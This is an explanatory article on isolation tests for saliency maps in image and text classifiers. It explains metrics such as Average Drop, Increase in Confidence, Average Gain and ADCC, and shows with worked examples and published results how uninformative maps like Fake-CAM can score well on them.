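# Isolation tests for saliency explanations: keeping only the highlighted part of an input and reading the model's confidence

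## What an isolation test asks

An isolation test checks a saliency map, which gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to a single prediction. Researchers keep the highest-scoring parts, blank out the rest, feed the result back to the model and read its confidence. The reasoning is that if the model was using the parts they kept, its confidence should not fall much. Sometimes it rises, which researchers commonly count in the map's favour.

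Isolation tests are still in use. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports the average drop in confidence and how often confidence rose across 200 test images. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies related step-by-step tests to a model that answers in sentences about pictures.

### Classifiers and confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and might choose among the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A text classifier takes a sequence of words, or of word fragments (tokens), and might choose between "positive review" and "negative review". For each class the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

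$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the classes are seal, otter and dog, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 54.6/64.7, or 0.84, for "seal", 0.11 for "otter" and 0.04 for "dog". The model predicts "seal" with confidence 0.84.

Confidence here means only the probability computed from the model's logits. Because the class probabilities must add up to one, the confidence in "seal" depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own. An isolation test normally keeps the class fixed, so it measures the probability of "seal" on the fragment even if the model now scores "otter" higher.

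### Saliency maps

A classifier's high confidence does not show which part of the input produced it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A good saliency map would reveal this by giving the snow the high scores.

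The scored parts can be single pixels, square patches, irregular patches of similar colour, or words. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "saliency map" for a map of how much the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Other writers use it for any map of scores, and the wider sense is more useful here because the same test applies to all such maps. A test is desirable because the methods can disagree. In a sentiment-analysis example reproduced in the textbook, several methods scored the words of the same text, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.01, so they cannot all have been right.

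The most common map in this literature comes from Grad-CAM, a method Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. Such a network passes an image through layers of small filters, and its last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map, which measures how much the logit would change if the cell's value changed slightly. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. For the networks in the original paper, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the image, so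 the highlighted region is always a soft blob. The sign-language study also had a 14 × 14 grid, and each cell covered a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, too coarse to separate one finger from the next.

### Sufficient or necessary

The isolation test has a companion, the occlusion test, which removes the highlighted part, keeps everything else, and checks whether the model's confidence falls. Both tests must replace the removed input with something, called the fill, because an image classifier accepts only a full grid of pixels. The fill can be black, grey or a blur in an image, or a mask token in a text.

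Isolation tests whether the highlighted part is sufficient for the prediction, while occlusion tests whether it is necessary. Dabkowski and Gal used this distinction to define two targets for a saliency map: the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The size requirement matters because a map that highlights the whole image passes both tests and explains nothing. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was tiny, showing parts of one seal's face and its whiskers, and the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal" from that region alone. The region that had to be removed to prevent a confident classification was much larger, because it had to include all the evidence for seals.

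*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines this formally. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on the full input $x$. For a set $S$ of parts, let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when everything outside $S$ is drawn from some reference distribution. The set $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient if $f_S(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is $\epsilon$-necessary if replacing only $S$ gives an average output within $\epsilon$ of the baseline, which is the average output when all of $x$ is replaced. A fixed black fill is the simplest reference distribution, with only one possible draw.

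Sufficiency is defined as a distance, so a rise in confidence from 0.7 to 0.95 counts against a set exactly as much as a fall from 0.7 to 0.45. Most isolation scores treat rises and falls differently. Average Drop, for example, counts a rise as zero, and Increase in Confidence rewards it. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) restates the isolation target as the smallest region that maximises the class score when pasted into a fixed reference image. Whether a fragment preserves the prediction is a different question from whether it pushes the score as high as possible, but the literature switches between the two.

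### Two patches, opposite verdicts

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". The two can also contradict each other. Suppose an image has only two informative patches, A and B. An "either patch suffices" model has confidence 0.9 if at least one patch is present, while a "both are needed" model has confidence 0.9 only if both are present. Otherwise, each model's confidence is 0.1. A saliency map highlights only A.

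| Model | Full image | Isolation test (A alone) | Occlusion test (B alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch suffices | 0.9 | 0.9: map passes | 0.9: map fails |
| Both are needed | 0.9 | 0.1: map fails | 0.1: map passes |

Within each row, the two tests return the same confidence because each test leaves the model with one patch, and each model treats the two patches alike. High confidence supports the explanation in an isolation test but counts against it in an occlusion test. In the formal terms above, A misses sufficiency by 0 and necessity by 0.8 in the first model, and misses sufficiency by 0.8 and necessity by 0 in the second.

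Both verdicts are correct, but each test can pass a map that omits a relevant patch. In the first model, a map that omits B passes the isolation test, although B would have supported the prediction just as well. In the second, a map that omits B passes the occlusion test, although A is useless without B. A map that highlights both patches passes both tests in both models, which is evidence for the map but doesn't show which model one has.

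The contradiction arises because the patches interact. Suppose instead that each patch adds 0.4 to a baseline of 0.1. Then A alone gives 0.5, B alone gives 0.5, and A accounts for half of the effect in both tests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list such independence between parts as an assumption behind using heat maps as explanations, but they decline to endorse it.

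In real images, a region is often sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) observes that in a photograph of several dogs, a map covering any one dog may be enough for a correct classification, but altering that dog alone would not change the prediction. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) created this situation deliberately, using two patches that contributed equally and either of which gave the full prediction by itself. A good map would mark both patches, but Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region to keep, tended to mark only one. The method optimises for success on the isolation test, which does not penalise leaving out the second patch.

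Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, and maps made from them are not designed to answer either question. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a model can be very sensitive to a pixel even when the rest of the image repeats the same information. Such a pixel would score highly without being necessary. A Grad-CAM map that fails an isolation test may therefore be wrong about the network, or it may fairly represent something the test does not measure.

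### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

Both tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the model uses. Faithfulness is separate from what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to a person. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

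An explanation can have either of the two properties without the other. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. Those are terrible reasons for calling someone a nurse, but the map seems to have described the model accurately. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A map that highlighted stethoscopes would have looked more reasonable but hidden the gender bias.

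A map can also look sensible because it follows the shapes in the image, whatever the model is doing. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compared maps before and after damage that left a network unable to classify anything. The correlations between the two were 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.920 for LayerCAM, so the maps barely changed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a milder version of this problem in a classifier of breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific methods they tried located the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods differed considerably when the researchers removed the highlighted patches and tracked confidence. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57 across three classes, but a map should still be judged by how well it reflects the model, including any bad reasons for its predictions.

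Careful evaluations therefore measure faithfulness separately from human judgments of the explanation. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, gives the passages that a model offers as its reasons one score for agreement with human annotators and another for faithfulness. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues measured faithfulness by changes in the model's confidence, and separately asked 13 people with no background in the field which of two maps better described the object.

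Measuring faithfulness without people still requires a standard, and the choice of standard matters. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion. They masked patches one at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the result with each saliency map over 2,510 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for an older gradient method. If any of those images had worked like the "either patch suffices" model, masking one patch at a time would have shown no effect anywhere, and a map that correctly marked both patches would have scored lower for doing so.

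That map would have scored well on an isolation test. But the test relies on the model's confidence in an input that hardly resembles a photograph, such as the whiskered scrap that scored over 90% as a seal. Dabkowski and Gal themselves say a person would struggle to recognise that scrap. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the model trained on. A classifier's training photographs normally include nothing like a small fragment on a black canvas, so training never tied its confidence on such an input to the right answer. Its confidence may depend as much on the black canvas as on the fragment.

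## Scores for a single isolated image

The best-known scores for an isolation test come from the Grad-CAM++ paper. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used them to check whether Grad-CAM++ maps were more faithful to the network than Grad-CAM maps.

The scores depend partly on how each method weights gradients. Grad-CAM averages them over each feature map, so a pattern that covers only a few cells gets a small weight. In a toy example from the paper, three patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 of a grid's 80 cells, and Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The two smaller ones nearly vanish from the map. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients cell by cell, which makes all three patterns show up equally strongly. As a result, its maps tend to cover more of the object and more of the image.

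### From a map to a score

The procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Run the network on the full image. Note the predicted class and the confidence in it, $y$.
2. Compute the saliency map for that class and stretch it to the size of the image.
3. Multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel. The result is the explanation map.
4. Run the network on the explanation map and note its confidence in the same class, $o$.

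Step 3 mostly dims pixels and deletes very few. Researchers usually rescale a map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. A score of 1 then leaves a pixel's brightness unchanged, 0.5 halves it, and 0 turns the pixel black. Because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, the explanation map looks like the original photograph under uneven lighting. A dog in an area with a score of 0.3 is dark but still visible, and the network may well recognise it. The highlighted object also loses brightness wherever its score is below 1, so some of the fall in confidence may come from dimming rather than missing content.

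Over $N$ images, the first two scores are:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; y_i-o_i)}{y_i}$$

$$\text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[o_i>y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A lower Average Drop and a higher Increase in Confidence are better. A third score, Win %, is the percentage of images on which one method's explanation map causes a smaller fall in confidence than another method's.

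Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected confidence to fall for both methods, possibly because masking removes context. They also expected it to rise on some images, "especially when the context is distracting". If a photograph shows a dog next to a cat, darkening the cat might raise the network's confidence in "dog". The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, which use the same two scores under other names, give a similar reason, that masking the background should help the model focus. This is a reasonable explanation for some images, but the score counts every rise, including any that occur because masking happened to lower the logits of the other classes.

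Four images are enough to show how the scores behave. The first is the paper's own example.

| Full image | Explanation map | Percentage drop | Rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | no |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.5% | no |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | yes |

Average Drop is (50 + 0 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 12.6%, and Increase in Confidence is 50%. Nearly all of the Average Drop comes from the first image. The third image counts as a failure in Increase in Confidence, although the network's confidence barely changed. If the confidence on the second image had risen to 0.99 instead of 0.66, both scores would have stayed the same. Because Average Drop divides by $y$, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

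### How Grad-CAM++ did on its own test

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the comparison on ImageNet with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. They repeated it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller photo collection, after training VGG-16 further on that collection. They also repeated it on 3,000 sports videos with a network that classifies short clips.

| Data | Method | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Win % |
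|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM++ | 36.84 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 46.56 | 13.42 | 29.28 |
| PASCAL VOC | Grad-CAM++ | 19.53 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
| PASCAL VOC | Grad-CAM | 28.54 | 21.43 | 39.44 |
| Sports videos | Grad-CAM++ | 59.79 | 6.68 | 94.09 |
| Sports videos | Grad-CAM | 95.26 | 0.84 | 5.91 |

Grad-CAM++ came out ahead on eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is Increase in Confidence on PASCAL VOC, where Grad-CAM scored 21.43% against 18.96%. The researchers don't discuss this and say that the PASCAL VOC results once again support their method. One possible explanation is that PASCAL VOC photographs often contain several kinds of object. If distracting objects hold confidence down, a narrower map removes more of them, and Grad-CAM's maps are narrower. On that reading the reversal fits the researchers' own account of why confidence rises, but it also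 means that a higher Increase in Confidence need not go with a lower Average Drop. (The two Win % figures for PASCAL VOC add up to 100.91, so either some ties counted for both methods or one figure is a misprint.)

Even with the better method on ImageNet, confidence also rose on only 17.05% of the images. We can't judge whether 17.05% or 13.42% is even a modest success without knowing what a worthless map would score.

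### A map that hides one pixel

To test these scores, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a deliberately uninformative map, Fake-CAM, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Fake-CAM assigns 1 to every pixel except the top-left one, which gets 0. Because the map is the same for every image and class, it cannot explain any particular prediction. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks, alongside Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and other class activation mapping methods.

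Fake-CAM's Average Drop was between 0.15% and 0.38%, far below that of any real method, because the network is given almost the entire image. Among the real methods, Score-CAM had the best Increase in Confidence on all six networks. It weights each feature map by how much confidence the network gains when given the image masked by that feature map alone.

| Network | Fake-CAM: Increase in Confidence | Score-CAM: Increase in Confidence |
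|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

On Increase in Confidence, Fake-CAM scored higher than every real method on four of the six networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It scored lower than Score-CAM on ResNet-101, and lower than both Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ (42.63%) on ResNeXt-101. These two exceptions, from Poppi and colleagues' table, contradict their statement that Fake-CAM did better on both scores for all the networks.

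The exceptions do little to justify the score. Blacking out one corner pixel changes the network's confidence by a tiny amount, upwards on some images and downwards on others. The score counts any rise in full, so a useless change like this should score somewhere near 50%. Leaving the image unchanged would score 0%, because the confidence would stay the same, so hiding a single pixel raises the score from 0% to about 45%.

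Grad-CAM++'s original Increase in Confidence, 17.05%, was well below what Fake-CAM later scored on the same type of network. A method with narrow maps can raise this score by removing less of the image, without getting better at finding what the network uses. Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM on ImageNet could have come about this way.

### Measuring the size of the rise

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, took up the problem. Zhang and colleagues call it "a fundamental flaw" in both scores, because a trivial map satisfies them, and they propose an additional score, Average Gain. Xplique's *Average Gain* page, part of the documentation for a software library of explanation methods, describes the calculation. It divides each rise in confidence by the largest rise that was possible, and counts falls as zero:

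$$\text{Average Gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; o_i-y_i)}{1-y_i}$$

In the four-image example, the rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is 15% of the available 0.40, and the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is 10% of the available 0.50. The other two images contribute zero, so Average Gain is 6.25%.

Average Gain usually gives tiny rises in confidence very little weight. With ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had a slightly higher Increase in Confidence than Grad-CAM (46.0% against 44.4%), but its Average Gain was 1.6%, against 17.6% for Grad-CAM. Tiny rises still count for a lot when the network is already almost certain. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 is half of the largest rise possible from 0.99, so it counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

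Average Gain also doesn't measure how far confidence fell on the images where it dropped. Zhang and colleagues tested ViT-B, a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Fake-CAM and XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, both had an Average Gain of 0.4%, but their Average Drops were 0.3% and 88.1%, respectively. Fake-CAM had left the images nearly intact, while masking with XGrad-CAM had removed most of the model's confidence. Average Gain should therefore be reported with Average Drop.

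Opti-CAM, the saliency method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has the highest Average Gain. For each image, it searches for the combination of feature maps that gives the explanation map the highest logit for the class. With ResNet-50, it reached an Average Gain of 68.8%, and confidence rose on 92.8% of the images. This shows that almost any photograph can be dimmed in a way that makes the network more confident. The result is weaker evidence for the quality of the maps, because Opti-CAM maximizes nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

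Opti-CAM did less well on tests it does not optimise for. Zhang and colleagues also used an insertion score, which averages the network's confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are added step by step, and a deletion score, which averages it as those pixels are removed. With ResNet-50, Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both, scoring 62.0 against 66.3 for insertion (higher is better) and 19.7 against 14.7 for deletion (lower is better). The researchers object that these two tests favour small, compact maps, which may be true, but Average Drop favours large, spread-out ones.

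### Charging for area

A map that keeps more of the image will usually have a lower Average Drop. Poppi and colleagues measured how much each method keeps by the average value of its maps, which they call Complexity. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a Complexity of 15.65% and an Average Drop of 66.42%, while Grad-CAM++ had a Complexity of 26.33% and an Average Drop of 32.88%. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a Complexity of 22.24% and an Average Drop of 32.99%, while Grad-CAM++ had 43.99% and 12.82%. The advantage of Grad-CAM++ must come partly from showing the network more of the image.

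Average Drop depends on which parts of the image a map keeps as well as how much it keeps. With ResNet-50, Score-CAM and a smoothed version of Grad-CAM++ both kept about 42% of the image, yet their Average Drops were 8.61% and 15.21%. The two effects are hard to separate, especially for a method like Extremal Perturbation, which deliberately keeps small regions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with ResNet-50, its Average Drop was 38.1%, about three times Grad-CAM's 12.2%, although its insertion score was the highest of all the methods.

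Poppi and colleagues' answer to Fake-CAM was to combine Average Drop with a charge for size. Their score, ADCC, has three ingredients, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. $D$ is Average Drop and $K$ is Complexity. The third, Coherency or $C$, measures whether the saliency method produces the same map again when it runs on the explanation map. It is the correlation between the old and new maps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with $K$ and $D$ subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

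$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{1-K}+\frac{1}{1-D}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its terms is. Fake-CAM has perfect Coherency and almost no Average Drop, but its Complexity $K$ is practically 1, so the term $1-K$ is practically 0. Its ADCC was 0.01% on all six networks, while real methods scored between 46% and 82%.

ADCC detects Fake-CAM but not a slightly different fake. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tests a map called HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The resulting explanation map is the whole photograph at half brightness. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods.

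HalfCAM's map never changes, so its Coherency is 1, and its Complexity is 0.5. If darkening the photograph doesn't lower the network's confidence, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75%. Even with an Average Drop of 61%, HalfCAM would narrowly beat the 53.52% that Poppi and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM with VGG-16. An even darker map might do better. At a uniform 0.3, an Average Drop of 10% would give an ADCC of about 85%, higher than that of any real method in their tests. ADCC penalises brightness, but a soft map can be darkened without hiding any part of the image. Coherency doesn't prevent this, because a map like HalfCAM's, which doesn't depend on the network at all, scores 1.

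Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces Average Drop in the formula with ROAD, an existing test that removes pixels in order of importance and then in the reverse order, and measures the difference in confidence. HalfCAM gives almost every pixel the same score, so it has no meaningful order and does badly on ROAD. To find out which score best identifies good maps, the researchers placed small geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carried no information about the class, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so they treated the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. They scored maps from ten saliency methods on four networks. ARCC had the highest correlation with the maps' similarity to the correct explanation, and Average Drop had the lowest, both here and on FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset.

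This is good evidence against using Average Drop by itself, with two reservations. First, a network might need only one corner to tell a triangle from a circle. A map that marked only that corner would be a fair account of the prediction and would pass an isolation test, but it would match the full shape poorly. Second, the paper's formula for Average Drop divides by $o$, the confidence on the explanation map, instead of $y$, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 is a 100% drop. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers' code does the same, their correlation is for a different score.

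A more direct remedy is to make every method keep the same amount of the image. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) introduced a method whose maps were wider than those of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Wider maps would have had an advantage on both scores, so the researchers repeated the test with a fixed area for all the methods, and theirs still scored higher. *FeatUp* (2024), a paper on sharpening the coarse grids inside image networks, builds this control into the score by keeping the half of the image with the highest map values and blurring the other half. Fake-CAM and HalfCAM gain nothing under such a rule, because their maps provide no basis for choosing which half to keep. However, no single fraction suits every photograph, since half the image is far more than a distant bird occupies but less than a face that fills the frame.

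Dabkowski and Gal had dealt with area in 2017 without fixing it in advance. Their score takes the tightest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, crops the image to that rectangle, enlarges the crop to the network's normal input size and reads the network's confidence, $p$. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the original image, the score is:

$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big)-\log(p)$$

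Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the full image at a confidence of 0.80 scores 0.22. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and keeps the confidence at 0.80 scores −1.16, and a crop that covers a tenth with a confidence of 0.40 scores −1.39. Halving the area exactly offsets halving the confidence. The last crop has half the confidence of the quarter-size crop but less than half its area, so it scores best even though the network gives the class less than an even chance. Shrinking a crop below 5% of the image brings no further benefit, a limit Dabkowski and Gal added because the score becomes unstable for very small areas.

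Fake-CAM gains nothing under this score because its rectangle is the whole image. Cropping to a plain rectangle also leaves little room for adding new patterns to the image, which multiplying by a mask can do. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask with barely visible effects that stops a network from recognising a tabby cat. But enlarging the crop changes the apparent size of the object and can distort its proportions, because the procedure ignores the rectangle's shape. Either change may affect confidence. A map that correctly marks two dogs in opposite corners also needs a rectangle that covers nearly the whole image. The score leaves out the confidence on the full image, so it rates the network and the map together, as Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge.

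### The same scores in current research

None of these repairs has displaced the original scores, and researchers still compare new methods on them. The published numbers vary so much that only figures from the same experiment are safe to compare. Three papers applied Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to VGG-16 and ImageNet validation images:

| Paper | Grad-CAM: Average Drop | Grad-CAM++: Average Drop | Grad-CAM: Increase in Confidence | Grad-CAM++: Increase in Confidence |
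|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.42 | 32.88 | 5.92 | 20.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14.2 | 17.1 | 40.6 | 33.4 |

Grad-CAM's Average Drop ranges from 14.2% to 66.42% across papers, and in the third paper it outperforms Grad-CAM++ on both scores. Plausible causes include the version of VGG-16, the layer that supplies the feature maps, the rescaling of the map, and whether the software multiplies the image by the map before or after subtracting the average colour. If it multiplies afterwards, low-scored areas turn grey instead of black. Whatever the cause, these details made more difference than the choice between the two methods.

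Some researchers respond by reporting more scores. *JAFAR* (2025), another paper on sharpening the grids inside image networks, reports Average Drop, Increase in Confidence, Average Gain and ADCC. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) keep the two original scores but average each over three fills: black, grey and a blurred copy of the image. This makes the results less dependent on any one fill. The separate figures are in a supplement.

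Schinagl and colleagues' results for a vision transformer show that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the test. MDA, which tunes each map to do well on insertion and deletion, had an insertion score of 0.611, clearly better than ViT-CX's 0.571. But its Average Drop was 48.67%, much worse than ViT-CX's 12.55%. The best Increase in Confidence for the predicted class was 45.57%, about what Fake-CAM scores on many networks. They did not include Fake-CAM or anything like it, so we can't tell from their table whether 45.57% is a good score.

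They also report each score for the true class, where the best Increase in Confidence is 50.98%. When the network misclassifies an image, its confidence in the true class is normally low to begin with and can rise a lot. Some of the difference between the true-class and predicted-class scores may therefore come from the network's mistakes. Papers that report only one version need to specify which class they used.

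*SVD-Fusion CAM*, from November 2026, omits Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, citing the flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified, and does not use Average Gain either. It uses measures of how well the map locates the object, along with insertion and deletion, but cautions that these last two also rely on inputs the network has never seen.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (August 2026) shows why the caution matters. Over 200 test images, the Average Drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. Confidence rose on 15 images with Grad-CAM and on one with Grad-CAM++. This ranking reverses the one in the original Grad-CAM++ paper. Here the Grad-CAM++ maps were narrower, fitting tightly around the fingers. The researchers conclude that the network uses the whole hand, so showing it only the fingers removes context it needs.

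They may be right, but a few bright fingers in a dark frame are also an out-of-distribution input, which the network may have been unable to handle. The insertion scores give some support to this second explanation. When the researchers restored pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the order given by Grad-CAM++, the network's average confidence was 0.774, against 0.605 for random order, so the map did rank useful pixels highly. This does not prove that the darkness caused the collapse, because the insertion score averages over many steps, including late ones when most of the image is visible, and even the blurred copy may hold useful context.

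Zhang and colleagues' results with VGG-16 have the same ambiguity. They used the box around the object as a saliency map and found an Average Drop of 67.2% when they kept only the box, compared with 44.0% when they kept only the background. They take this as evidence that networks rely heavily on context, and that locating the object is therefore a different goal from explaining the prediction. But they did not make the two regions equal in size, and blacking out everything outside the box also creates hard edges and a large empty area.

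A control could help separate these explanations in the sign-language study. The researchers could have shifted each Grad-CAM++ map to another part of its image, keeping the amount of darkness the same, and compared the drops in confidence. They could also have kept the fingers and blurred the rest instead of darkening it. If confidence had recovered with the blur, the darkness would have been the more likely cause, although the blur would also have restored some of the context. Their table includes a random control for insertion and deletion, but the control's entries for Average Drop and Increase in Confidence are blank.

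## Why confidence can rise when input is removed

The Grad-CAM++ paper predicts that confidence will rise when masking removes a distraction. This does happen, but confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the part of the input that was kept.

### A rival class loses its evidence

Take the photograph of a dog next to a cat again, and suppose that a map highlights most of the dog. The classifier has three classes, and its logits change as follows:

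| Class | Logit, full image | Confidence, full image | Logit, fragment | Confidence, fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Cat | 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ball | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

Confidence in "dog" rises from 0.72 to 0.91 even though the logit for "dog" has fallen. Masking removed some of the evidence for the dog but much more of the evidence for the cat.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general rule. If $x$ is the strength of some part of the input, $s_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability, then

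$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

A part of the input therefore supports a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, masking changed the three logits by −1, −3 and 0, which is a weighted average of about −1.5. "Dog" lost less than the average, so its probability went up. (The rule is exact only for tiny changes, but it gives the right direction here.)

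A rise of this kind shows that the removed area favoured "cat", but it is weak evidence that the map found what makes the network answer "dog". A worse map might keep only the dog's tail, halving the "dog" logit from 4 to 2. With the other two logits at 0, confidence would be 0.79, which is still a rise.

*Score-CAM* (2019) gives an example using a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, for which the network predicts the dog. A map for "tiger cat" built from logits highlighted both animals, while one built from probabilities highlighted only the cat. A plausible explanation is that the dog's region raises the "tiger cat" logit somewhat but the "boxer" logit far more, which lowers the probability of "tiger cat".

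Reporting logits alongside probabilities would expose such cases, but a single logit can also mislead because, as Lerma and Lucas point out, adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the fragment's logits had been 5, 2 and 2, the confidences would be the same as in the table, but the logit for "dog" would seem to have risen.

Differences between logits avoid this problem. In both versions, the lead of "dog" over "cat" grows from 1 to 3, and its lead over "ball" shrinks from 4 to 3. The shrinking lead shows that "dog" lost evidence, as long as masking did not create evidence for "ball".

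With 1,000 classes, a more practical option is to subtract the average logit from each class's logit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) applies a similar correction to saliency scores. The correction works best with many classes, because a large drop in one competing logit then barely changes the average. With only three classes, the corrected logit for "dog" would rise from 1.67 to 2, which hides the loss again.

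### The answer to a blank canvas

A classifier outputs probabilities for any grid of pixels, including a completely black one. Its layers contain constants, called biases, that contribute to the logits whatever the input is. The network therefore favours some classes by default, and its confidence in one of them can rise merely because the rest of the image has been removed.

Suppose 90% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, and the trained network gives "healthy" a probability of 0.90 on a black image. It gives a particular scan 0.80. A map that keeps only a sliver of that scan might raise the confidence to 0.89. This would count as a success under the Increase in Confidence metric, although the sliver contributed nothing to the rise.

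Good evidence suggests that networks often fall back on a default like this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. For ordinary classifiers, that constant was close to the class frequencies in the training data.

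According to the researchers, this happens because unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate. They calculated what two small networks would output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and the outputs were again close to the class frequencies.

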